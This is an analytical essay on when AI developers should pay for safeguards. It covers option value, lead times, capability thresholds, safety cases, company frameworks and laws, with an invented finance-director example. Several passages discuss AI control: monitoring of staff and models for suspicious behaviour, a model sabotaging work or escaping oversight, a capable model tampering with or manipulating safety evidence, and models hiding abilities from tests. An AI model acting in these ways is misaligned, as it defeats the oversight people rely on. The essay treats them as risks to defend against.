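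If she builds now, the average chance is 2.6%, so the safeguard is worth 0.026 × 0.4 × 500, or $5.2bn a year. Over five years that comes to $26bn, minus its cost K. If she waits, she will build only if the chance turns out to be 5%. She then gets four years of protection worth $10bn a year, or $40bn minus K. This happens half the time, so waiting is worth 20 − K/2. (These sums ignore interest and assume that K is too high to be worth paying at 0.2%.)

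| Cost of the safeguard | Value of building now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| $8bn | $18bn | $16bn |
| $12bn | $14bn | $14bn |
| $20bn | $6bn | $10bn |
| $30bn | −$4bn | $5bn |

Waiting is better than building now only if the safeguard costs more than $12bn. A decision-maker who relied on an ordinary calculation would build at any price below $26bn, which is a mistake if the price is above $12bn. At $30bn she would reject the safeguard for good, when she should reconsider it in a year.

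Option value has two meanings that are easy to confuse. If the director waited a year to decide on the $20bn safeguard and learned nothing, building it would then be worth only $0.8bn. Learning the true chance would raise that to $10bn, a gain of $9.2bn. But by waiting she would also lose the first year's protection, worth $5.2bn, so she would end up only $4bn better off than if she had built at once. Fisher treated Arrow and Fisher's option value and Dixit and Pindyck's as equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates them. Arrow and Fisher's is the value of learning to someone who has already waited, here $9.2bn. Dixit and Pindyck's is the net gain from waiting, here $4bn, which is the figure the director needs.

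For the $20bn safeguard, waiting is better only if she also has at least a 57% chance of settling the question within the year. Watching for attacks would teach her little, because a year without one would lower her probability that the 5% figure is right only from 50% to about 49%. If she waits, she should pay people to search for pathways, test the model and study near misses.

There is little evidence on how large option values are. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. In that study, option value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

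### Money spent and harm done

The OECD chapter also considers the argument that governments should wait for better science before acting on climate change. Money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, which is a reason to wait, but the warming may also be irreversible, which is a reason to act. The director faces the same trade-off. If she waits a year, she has an even chance of saving the safeguard's whole cost, but society is exposed to an irreversible loss in the meantime. If that loss were $1,000bn instead of $500bn, waiting would be better only for a safeguard costing more than $24bn.

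Delay can also remove the chance to act later. Suppose waiting a year brings a 10% chance that someone steals the model in the meantime and makes the safeguard useless. Waiting is then worth a tenth less, and it is better than building now only if the safeguard costs more than about $14.5bn.

The monitoring is different because the developer pays for it each year and can stop. At a 2.6% chance of attack, the first year of monitoring is worth $5.2bn and costs $2bn. If the director then learns that the true chance is 0.2%, she can switch it off. She would learn this whether or not the monitoring was running, so waiting for the information would only lose her the first year's net benefit of $3.2bn. She might learn more with the monitoring on, since it would record near misses.

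Real monitoring is rarely this easy to start and stop. The developer may have to buy special equipment and train investigators, and it can't recover that money. If these set-up costs came on top of the $2bn a year, she should still start now unless they exceeded $6.4bn.

### When the warning comes too late

The developer could instead wait to build the defence until something suggests that an attack is close, such as a near miss or a rival's model with the feared ability. Whether this plan succeeds depends on the lead time, the time between deciding on a safeguard and having it work.

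Suppose work on the monitoring starts only when a warning arrives, and takes nine months. The attack could come at any time in the twelve months after the warning, with every time equally likely. The monitoring would be ready only if the attack came at least nine months after the warning, which has a one in four chance. Monitoring that would stop 40% of attacks if it were already running would therefore stop only 10% under this plan.

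Nobody has a record of warning times for AI attacks, but models are improving quickly, which is a reason to expect short ones. METR measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. In METR's original data, this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Over the nine months of set-up, the tasks that models could manage would become 2.4 times as long at the older rate and 5.7 times as long at the newer one. At the newer rate, engineers could finish a defence against a model that was already well out of date.

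The doubling time seems more reliable than the task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's estimates to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while one plausible kind of error could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

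A stronger challenge comes from work inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with the lengths of tasks that models complete 80% of the time in real research. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that slower growth is the better guide to what attackers can do, the director has more time than METR's trend implies. But breaking into a computer resembles METR's tasks more than most office work does, because the attacker can see at once whether it has worked.

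AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR examined this from inside Anthropic and found, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take some of this on trust. If a doubled pace halved warning times, the longest would be six months, which is too short for a defence with a nine-month lead time.

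Fast progress also makes waiting for research less useful. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial because its quick biology tests no longer gave clear results, but reports that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The director could likewise spend a year learning how dangerous last year's model was, so her chance of getting a useful answer may fall short of the 57% needed to justify the wait.

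### Ways to buy time

She also has an option between full monitoring and nothing. The developer could design and test the monitoring and train a small team, but leave the monitoring switched off. Suppose this costs $0.5bn a year and cuts the lead time from nine months to three. The monitoring would be ready in time for three warnings in four, and would stop 30% of attacks instead of 10%. Leaving aside the cost of running it after a warning, the preparation pays for itself if the chance of attack is above 0.5% a year. The 100 Days Mission for vaccines is a similar attempt to do the slow work early.

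Spare capacity can also shorten the lead time. The developer could reserve computers for the monitoring and, until then, use them for work that can be interrupted. But engineers would have to update the design for each new model and run drills to check that the reserve still worked. Otherwise it could prove inadequate when needed, as the American respirator stockpile did.

A developer can also improve its models more slowly, which delays the danger instead of the safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should do this "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In November he proposed legislation that would make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

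Suppose such a wait delays the dangerous model, and so the attack, by its full length, while the warning comes when it would have come anyway. Every warning then lasts that much longer:

| Waiting period | Chance of being too late, nine-month lead time | Chance of being too late, three-month lead time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% |
| 14 days | 71% | 21% |
| 60 days | 58% | 8% |
| 90 days | 50% | 0% |

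Preparing the design in advance helps more than waiting 90 days, and the two work well together. But these figures are the most favourable to waiting. Waiting would do nothing to stop an attack with the new model, because customers could still use it. It would give little extra warning if a foreign rival did not also wait, and it would delay any good the next model might do.

Anthropic has begun with more limited delays. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will try a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and work on the model's alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

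A 14-day wait after every new model may achieve more than the six-week delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and the figures for the 60-to-90-day wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

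Lifland would like a longer wait, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the benefits of powerful AI are so great. The director can usefully ask what the developer would do with the time, since ninety days is enough to finish a defence that engineers have already designed but probably not to invent one.

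### Switching a safeguard off

Starting the monitoring now is better than waiting a year only if the developer can stop it later. If the developer had to keep paying for five years whatever it learned, starting now would be worth $16bn, the same as waiting. If it can stop when the chance turns out to be 0.2%, starting now is worth $19.2bn. The option to stop is therefore worth $3.2bn, provided the developer would use it.

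Safeguards can be hard to end. In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to set off a bomb hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami. Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025) reports that the US government began requiring passengers to take off their shoes at security in 2006 and ended the rule in July 2025. Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025) reports that members of the PreCheck programme, which costs about $78 for five years, had been able to keep their shoes on since 2013.

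An official who ends a rule like this can expect blame if a bomber later gets through, but she is unlikely to be blamed for another year of slow queues if she keeps it. Officials therefore have a reason to keep a rule whether or not it works. In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier says that the most important improvements since 2001 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who fight back, and that much of the rest was "security theater". He may be right about hijackings, but a man with a bomb in his shoe does not need to reach the cockpit, so stronger doors are no reason to stop checking shoes.

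The homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, gave a better and more testable reason for ending the shoes-off rule, saying that new scanners and other layers of screening had made it unnecessary. The department's inspector general sent covert testers through checkpoints and warned her office in August 2025, weeks after the change. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* describes his classified report that November, which found that many full-body scanners could not effectively detect threats in shoes.

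Noem testified that the department had carried out all of the inspector general's recommendations. In March 2026 he wrote that he had seen no evidence of this, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy* reports that the airport security agency also missed a 90-day legal deadline to respond, and that Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded the return of the shoes-off rule in April. The government may have kept the rule too long for some passengers and still ended it before the replacement was ready.

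The director can lower the risk of both mistakes by deciding, before the monitoring begins, how it will end. She could give it an expiry date, so that it stops unless someone makes the case for it again. But it might then lapse only because people forget to renew it or can't agree, as happened to parts of the American pandemic law. Since the monitoring would take nine months to rebuild, she should start the review well before the expiry date and have a cheaper version ready to take over.

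She also needs reviews between those dates. Anthropic, for example, plans to publish risk reports every three to six months. At METR's latest doubling time, models can manage tasks about three times as long after six months and ten times as long after a year, so an annual review could miss a great deal. A new model or a serious near miss should also prompt a review.

Finally, she can agree with the staff on what each finding would mean:

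| Finding | What the director does |
|---|---|
| The whole range for the chance of attack is below 1% a year | Stops the monitoring |
| Coverage in tests with secret classes of attack falls below 8% | Stops or redesigns it, because it would not pay even at a 5% chance |
| A cheaper safeguard appears to stop the same attacks | Runs both, tests the new one, then switches |
| A year passes without an attack | Continues |

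When she does stop, she can begin with the least dangerous uses of the model and watch what happens. She should keep the design and a few trained staff for a while, because if those staff leave, starting again will take another nine months.

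## Choosing what triggers the spending: threat models, capability thresholds or safety arguments

So far the finance director has been deciding about one model, but the developer in the invented example may release several a year, and she doesn't want to repeat the whole argument for each. She needs a trigger, a finding that obliges the developer to start paying. She could make the developer pay only once the security staff describe an attack, or only once testers find a dangerous ability. She could also make it pay unless someone shows that the model is safe enough without the monitoring.

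### An older dispute in defence planning

During the 1990s the US Defense Department sized its forces mainly to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, usually with Iraq and North Korea in mind. Planners could count North Korea's tanks, study the roads they would use and work out how many aircraft it would take to stop them. But forces built for these known enemies might do badly against a different one.

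The US Department of Defense announced a move to "capabilities-based" planning in its Quadrennial Defense Review of September 2001. Planners would focus more on how an enemy might fight, for example by surprise or with unconventional weapons, than on who the enemy was or where the war would be. Officials had written most of the review before the attacks of 11 September, which seemed to confirm the need for this approach.

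Critics complained that planners could not determine how much was enough without a named enemy. A planner can calculate how many missiles would stop a particular army, but not how many would stop an unidentified one. Each of the armed services could also present the equipment it already wanted as a useful capability. The defence analyst Michael Fitzsimmons argued in 2006 that when planners treat the future as unpredictable, leaders fall back on their existing beliefs because no analysis contradicts those beliefs.

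In practice, the planners kept planning for specific threats. The 2001 review still called for forces that could fight two overlapping wars and win one of them decisively, and officials continued to write scenarios to test those forces. Paul Davis, a RAND analyst who championed capabilities-based planning, wanted the department to prepare for a wide range of circumstances within a budget that forced it to choose. His approach also needs scenarios, and more of them than threat-based planning does. AI developers have ended up with a similar mix of threat-based and capability-based planning.

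### Waiting for a threat model

Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks a danger most closely, and prepares safeguards for it, only if the danger meets five criteria. The model in the invented example meets some of them easily:

| Criterion | What it requires | The model in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway from the ability to severe harm | Depends on how much detail counts as a pathway |
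| Measurable | Tests can closely follow the ability behind the harm | Meets it, since testers can measure hacking skill |
| Severe | A plausible threat model ends in thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | The loss is large enough, but the threat model is only a sketch |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of, say, 2021 | Probably meets it |
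| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can put it right | Meets it for a sudden blackout, perhaps not for slow damage |

The first criterion seems to rule out the monitoring because the staff cannot say how an attack would go, but OpenAI requires less detail than that in its own cybersecurity category. A model reaches the highest threshold there if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI's pathway is that someone could then hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself. OpenAI doesn't name the flaw, the attacker or the victim. The invented model would probably qualify by that standard, and the staff and the director may be arguing about how detailed a description has to be.

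There is a strong case for this kind of trigger. OpenAI tracks only three categories (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself), so it can write separate tests and safeguards for each. One threshold is whether a model gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Researchers can test this by giving some volunteers the model and others a search engine. The criteria would also let the director turn down the head of facilities, because an undescribed disaster doesn't meet the first two.

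OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired its own criteria. In that framework, from early 2025, Meta started with catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of a biological weapon, and wrote threat scenarios that could lead to each one. It then asked whether a model would make possible a scenario that otherwise would not be. If so, and if Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop developing the model. If the model would only help substantially, Meta would hold back its release until the risk came down. A developer that follows this method is unlikely to waste money guarding against an ability that is unlikely to lead to catastrophe. But a model could be extremely good at something dangerous and trigger neither response, because nobody had written the scenario.

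In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) called its list of dangers "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made the search for "unknown unknowns" one of the framework's five main elements. Staff would follow new research, watch for misuse and keep asking whether the list needed another category. The 2025 version has no such standing search. OpenAI reviews its categories periodically, or when it learns something significant, and studies less developed dangers in separate research categories.

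Critics objected that adding a danger to the list once somebody has found it is very different from guarding against dangers nobody has found. They argued that listing threats and blocking each one may work while people can anticipate what a model might do, but will fail against a system more capable than the people who wrote the list. They also disliked the removal of persuasion, which was one of four tracked categories in 2023 and is in neither list in 2025. A slow harm may fail the criterion that damage be instantaneous or irremediable, but if a model could talk people into almost anything, they might not want to undo the damage.

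The critics are right that the two approaches differ, but the 2023 process was weaker than it sounds. OpenAI had promised to look for new dangers and define levels of risk for any it found, but not to pay for safeguards against dangers it had yet to find. The finance director's equivalent would be a permanent research budget, and she would still have to decide whether to fund the monitoring.

That budget matters, though, because under the same five criteria, a developer that employs nobody to look for attack pathways will seem to face fewer dangers than one that employs thirty people, and will spend less on safeguards. A developer that requires a threat model should therefore also pay for the search. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so it may change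 the criteria.

### Waiting for a dangerous ability

Holden Karnofsky, who made the argument about hundreds of millions of AI copies, has also proposed "tripwires", abilities that a developer commits to act on once a model has them. If a model could talk a beginner through making a weapon of mass destruction, for instance, the developer would have to make sure that customers could not easily get that help. The developer promises this before any model has the ability, so its engineers know which safeguards to prepare, and its safety staff don't have to persuade the company to add them when a profitable model is ready for release.

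A tripwire suits the director's problem because testers can measure hacking skill without knowing how an attack would work. Karnofsky still wanted every tripwire to be based on a plausible threat model, because otherwise a developer could not tell a dangerous ability from one that is merely impressive.

#### Compute, capability and risk

The simplest trigger is compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and California's rules for frontier developers start at 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer knows this number before training starts and can apply the threshold without a threat model. But compute is a crude guide to danger, because better methods produce more capable models with the same compute, so it is most useful for deciding which models to test.

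A risk threshold might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage. In the invented example, the break-even probability of 1% a year could serve as the risk threshold. Leonie Koessler and colleagues compared these approaches in 2024 and found risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to apply reliably. They advised companies to set a risk threshold, use it to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

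The director could follow this advice with a set of difficult break-in tests. Suppose the staff think that if a workable pathway exists, there is a 10% chance that someone will find and use it this year. They think the chance that a pathway exists is 2% for a model that fails the tests and 20% for a model that passes. The yearly chance of an attack is then 0.2% for a model that fails and 2% for one that passes, so the staff can use the tests to judge whether a model's risk is probably above or below 1%.

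The tests don't have to be very accurate. Monitoring a model with a 2% chance of attack is worth $4bn a year and costs $2bn, a gain of $2bn. Monitoring one with a 0.2% chance costs the same but is worth $0.4bn, a loss of $1.6bn. If she monitors every model that passes, she gains overall as long as more than 44% of them have the 2% chance.

She also has to set the threshold low enough to leave time for building the monitoring. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours. At the fastest recent pace METR has measured, the length of tasks models can complete grows 5.7-fold in the nine months it takes to set up the monitoring. Work would therefore have to begin when models could complete tasks of about 17 hours. Anthropic used to require a sixfold safety buffer in its tests for a similar reason. It dropped the figure in 2024, saying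 the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

#### The threat models inside capability thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, in version 3.4, which took effect in July. They look like descriptions of what a model can do, but most also say who would do the harm and what the harm would be:

| Threshold | Who would cause the harm | The harm | What it leaves open |
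|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Which weapon, and where they would use it |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | A team with millions of dollars that lacks a world-leading specialist | An event at least as bad as COVID-19 | The design of the weapon |
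| Untrustworthy AI in important settings | The model itself, with access to sensitive systems | Sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | How it would carry out the sabotage |
| Automated research | Almost anyone, including states, company insiders and the model | Threats to international security or a sudden shift in the balance of power | Nearly everything |

The first two rows are threat models with a few details missing. In the second, Anthropic identifies the obstacle that an AI model would remove. A team that wants to design a new weapon currently has to recruit one of a few hundred leading experts, and the threshold concerns a model that could replace that expert. A defender who knows this can look for the kinds of questions the team would otherwise have asked the expert.

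Unlike the other rows, the last one also covers threats that are not on the list. Anthropic worries that AI could speed up research in fields such as weapons, energy and robotics, and above all in AI itself. In that case, the policy says, all the other listed threats "(and more)" could develop very quickly. The threshold is based on the acceleration that would produce these further threats, so nobody has to say what they are.

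The safeguards Anthropic plans for this threshold are correspondingly general. It wants an "eyes on everything" system that records all critical work on developing AI and uses AI to search the records for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from Anthropic's published principles. This resembles the monitoring in the invented example. Anthropic also plans research projects on unusually strong security to protect against the world's best-resourced attackers.

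A threshold that covers so much is hard to measure, and Anthropic has admitted that this one "has proven difficult to operationalize". It will consider that a model has crossed the threshold if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress reaches double its previous pace, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. "Double" means that a year brings as much progress as two years used to, so if a normal year multiplied the effective computing behind a model by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81. In July Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons.

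Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks, so the invented model's hacking skill alone would trigger nothing, although Anthropic can discuss threats outside the table in its risk reports. The same skill would probably call for strong safeguards under OpenAI's framework. A capability threshold protects against unspecified pathways only if someone has chosen the right capability.

#### A limit on general ability

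One way around that gap is to measure general ability, without any particular misuse in mind. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards to pass each limit.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that came next in a passage, its perplexity on them would be 4, which is about as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely words. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

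This would catch a model that became dangerous in a way nobody had thought to test. It would also place the same burden on a model that wrote excellent poetry but posed no danger with computers. It might miss some dangerous changes, because a developer can teach a model to use hacking tools without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a more useful test for the director than raw intelligence. But Constantin points out that OpenAI does not say where that limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

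### Making the developer argue that the model is safe

Under both of the previous triggers, someone has to find something before the developer pays. The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has the burden of proof. The director thinks the chance of attack is somewhere between 0.3% and 3% a year, so the staff cannot show that it is above 1%, and the developer cannot show that it is below 1%. The developer will therefore have to buy the monitoring if it has the burden of proof, but will not buy it if the staff do.

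A safety case puts the burden on the developer to argue that its system is safe enough. Engineers in safety-critical industries were writing these arguments long before AI developers adopted them, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Each argument covers a system in a particular setting, so a model might be safe enough for a dozen researchers in a locked laboratory but too dangerous for the public. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute also recommend the method, though Hilton, Buhl and colleagues acknowledge in *Safety Cases* that questions remain about how to do it.

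Anthropic has moved towards this approach in stages. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they could miss new risks, and began to require a positive case that each model was well short of the thresholds. Its earlier policies also listed the controls it would need at each level of danger. In 2026 it dropped such lists for future models, calling them "overly rigid", and it now recommends that developers make "a strong argument". For known biological weapons, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use its products or steal its weights. The recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them all if its competitors do not.

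OpenAI set out its own guidelines in September 2026. It wants staff to complete structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI describes full safety cases as something it is working towards. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account, describes the procedure:

1. The team explains how its training methods, the isolation of the model and the monitoring will keep the risk down.
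2. Somebody else writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the training run.
4. If staff don't acknowledge an urgent alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect immediately.

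The written dissent is a good defence against a team that has persuaded itself, and the last step allows for a sound argument suddenly becoming unsound. The director could use both. She could let the developer skip the monitoring while its safety case holds, and start the monitoring if the case fails. But the nine-month lead time would then be a problem unless the developer could also pause the model, as OpenAI's guidelines require for training.

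#### What a safety case can say about unlisted dangers

A safety case spares the staff from having to describe an unspecified pathway, but the developer cannot describe it either and may write a careful argument about only the dangers it knows. Even OpenAI's guidelines, according to 卜, require monitoring to be good at catching known kinds of misbehaviour. That requirement is sensible, but a monitor could meet it and still be useless against a new kind.

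Suppose the developer lists nine routes to a disaster and shows that each has a 0.05% chance of succeeding this year. Together they come to about 0.45%, well below 1%. But the true total would be above 1% if the missing routes accounted for more than 55% of the total risk. In the fault-tree experiments, the hidden branches accounted for between 44% and 61% of the failures. Those results don't give a figure for AI, but they make a gap of that size easy to imagine.

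Some safety arguments also cover attacks that nobody has described. If a model cannot write working attack code, it cannot take part in any attack that needs some. A developer can make this argument in a few pages and support it with tests. Anthropic expects early safety cases about sabotage by its models to rely heavily on such limits on capability. Isolation can support a similar argument, since a model with no connection to the outside world cannot break into a bank by any method that requires one.

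The argument from weakness no longer holds once the model becomes capable, which is when the director needs it most. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards would stop an attack or that the model would not attempt one. Anthropic suggests combining restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive people. All of these can fail in ways nobody has thought of, and a capable model might also tamper with the evidence. Anthropic accepts that once AI systems do much of the research behind a safety assessment, people will have to consider whether those systems have manipulated it.

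The director can ask for more than a list of blocked routes. The developer should show how well its searchers found hidden flaws, how its safeguards performed against classes of attack their designers had never seen, and which steps an unknown attack would still have to take. It should also give its own probability for the catch-all and defend that estimate, because a case that omits the catch-all in effect gives it a probability of zero.

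Someone also has to decide whether the safety argument is good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on a risk report. Outside review is required in only a few cases, including when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that outsiders cannot judge it. Anthropic says that two companies may have very different ideas of a good assessment, and that third parties should ideally set the standard. A developer that judges its own argument can satisfy this trigger with a weak one, but a hostile reviewer can reject every argument because no one can prove that a model is safe.

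### What the law requires

The companies' frameworks came before the laws. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

California requires large frontier developers to publish how they decide whether a model has abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to review their frameworks at least once a year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1bn of damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

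The invented attack is easily large enough. It would clearly count if the model acted by itself, but perhaps not if a human hacker directed every step. The word "foreseeable" also benefits a developer that has not looked very hard for dangers. California requires developers to explain how they assess the dangers on its list, but does not require them to search for others.

European rules go further. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and their sources. A 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also follow a structured process to identify other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society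 as a whole. Their testing must include open-ended exploration to find unexpected behaviour.

Under the code, a signatory must therefore search for new dangers, much as OpenAI had to under its own 2023 framework. The signatory must also write scenarios for each risk it identifies, so the next step is again a threat model. The law does not require anyone to pay for a safeguard against a danger the search misses.

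OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines the two sets of rules, using "systemic risk" for the dangers covered by either law. It applies to released models and, in some cases, to models OpenAI uses internally, where the concern is that they might evade human oversight.

### Matching the trigger to the price

The director can use different triggers for different safeguards. She could start the cheaper $0.5bn version of the monitoring whenever a model passes the break-in tests. Full monitoring is worth the extra $1.5bn a year only if the chance of attack is above 2%. A pass on those tests alone would suggest a chance of about 2%, so she could ask for more evidence before spending the extra money, such as a near miss or a rough threat model that the cheaper version would not cover.

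She could also let the developer avoid the first payment with a safety case that someone outside the training team has tried to break. A fully described attack would be a reason to buy a defence against that attack, in addition to the general one. These arrangements would cover some of the weaknesses of each trigger:

| Trigger | What it misses | What it costs | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
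| Threat model | Attacks that nobody has described, or that someone describes too late | A permanent team to search for pathways | Specialists, though publishing the details may help attackers |
| Compute threshold | Dangerous models that needed little computing | Almost nothing to measure, but harmless large models need testing too | Anyone who can see the developer's computing records |
| Capability threshold | Abilities that nobody chose to test, and ones a model hides | Repeated testing, and safeguards for some models that no one would have misused | Outside testers with full access to the model |
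| Risk threshold | Whatever the estimate leaves out, including a neglected catch-all | Months of expert work for a figure that may still be a wide range | Other experts, who may reasonably disagree |
| Safety argument | Dangers missing from the argument | Staff time and possible delays to every major training run | Reviewers with access to the developer's evidence and the power to reject it |

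## What happened when AI developers used these triggers

Developers began writing capability thresholds in 2023, when no model was close to reaching one. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have had to decide what to do about a model that might have reached one. The finance director can learn from what they did, and from an attack in July 2026 by a model that OpenAI had not thought capable enough to need monitoring.

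### Biology: a threshold nobody could confirm

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards for its new model, Claude Opus 4. The safeguards were meant for a model that could help people with modest skills and resources make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out. The safeguards included classifiers that screen conversations for help with weapons, and better protection for the model's weights.

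Anthropic had described these safeguards in detail in September 2023, so its engineers had twenty months to work towards them. Anthropic says it met the requirements at a reasonable cost, and the classifiers later became much cheaper to run.

Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. This mostly did not happen, partly because Anthropic could not prove that it had reached one. In February 2026 it described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high, just as passing a written driving test is not enough to show that someone can drive.

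#### A trial with 153 beginners

The closest thing to a practical test is to have beginners attempt the work in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) did this with 153 people between June and August 2025, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned about half to use AI models and the rest to rely on the internet. Everyone attempted a set of tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

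In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, or about four people versus five. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but even that could plausibly have been chance. The researchers' best estimate from the pooled results was that AI made a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

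This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. If half the AI group had finished, the difference would have been obvious. But so few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the completion rate, so the lack of a significant difference does not rule out that the models helped.

The trial is a poor guide to the risk from models released since, because they are much more capable and people have had more practice using AI. But it still gives a reason to doubt written biology tests. Models that did well on them gave beginners little help in the lab, so a newer model's high score may also exaggerate the danger. Only another trial could show by how much, and stronger models would probably be out before it finished.

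#### Early or excessive?

If AI gave beginners so little help in 2025, Anthropic probably added its safeguards before it needed them. But in 2026 it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of a later model, had reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards therefore seem early rather than excessive, and if adding them early was a mistake, it was a forgivable one because they cost little.

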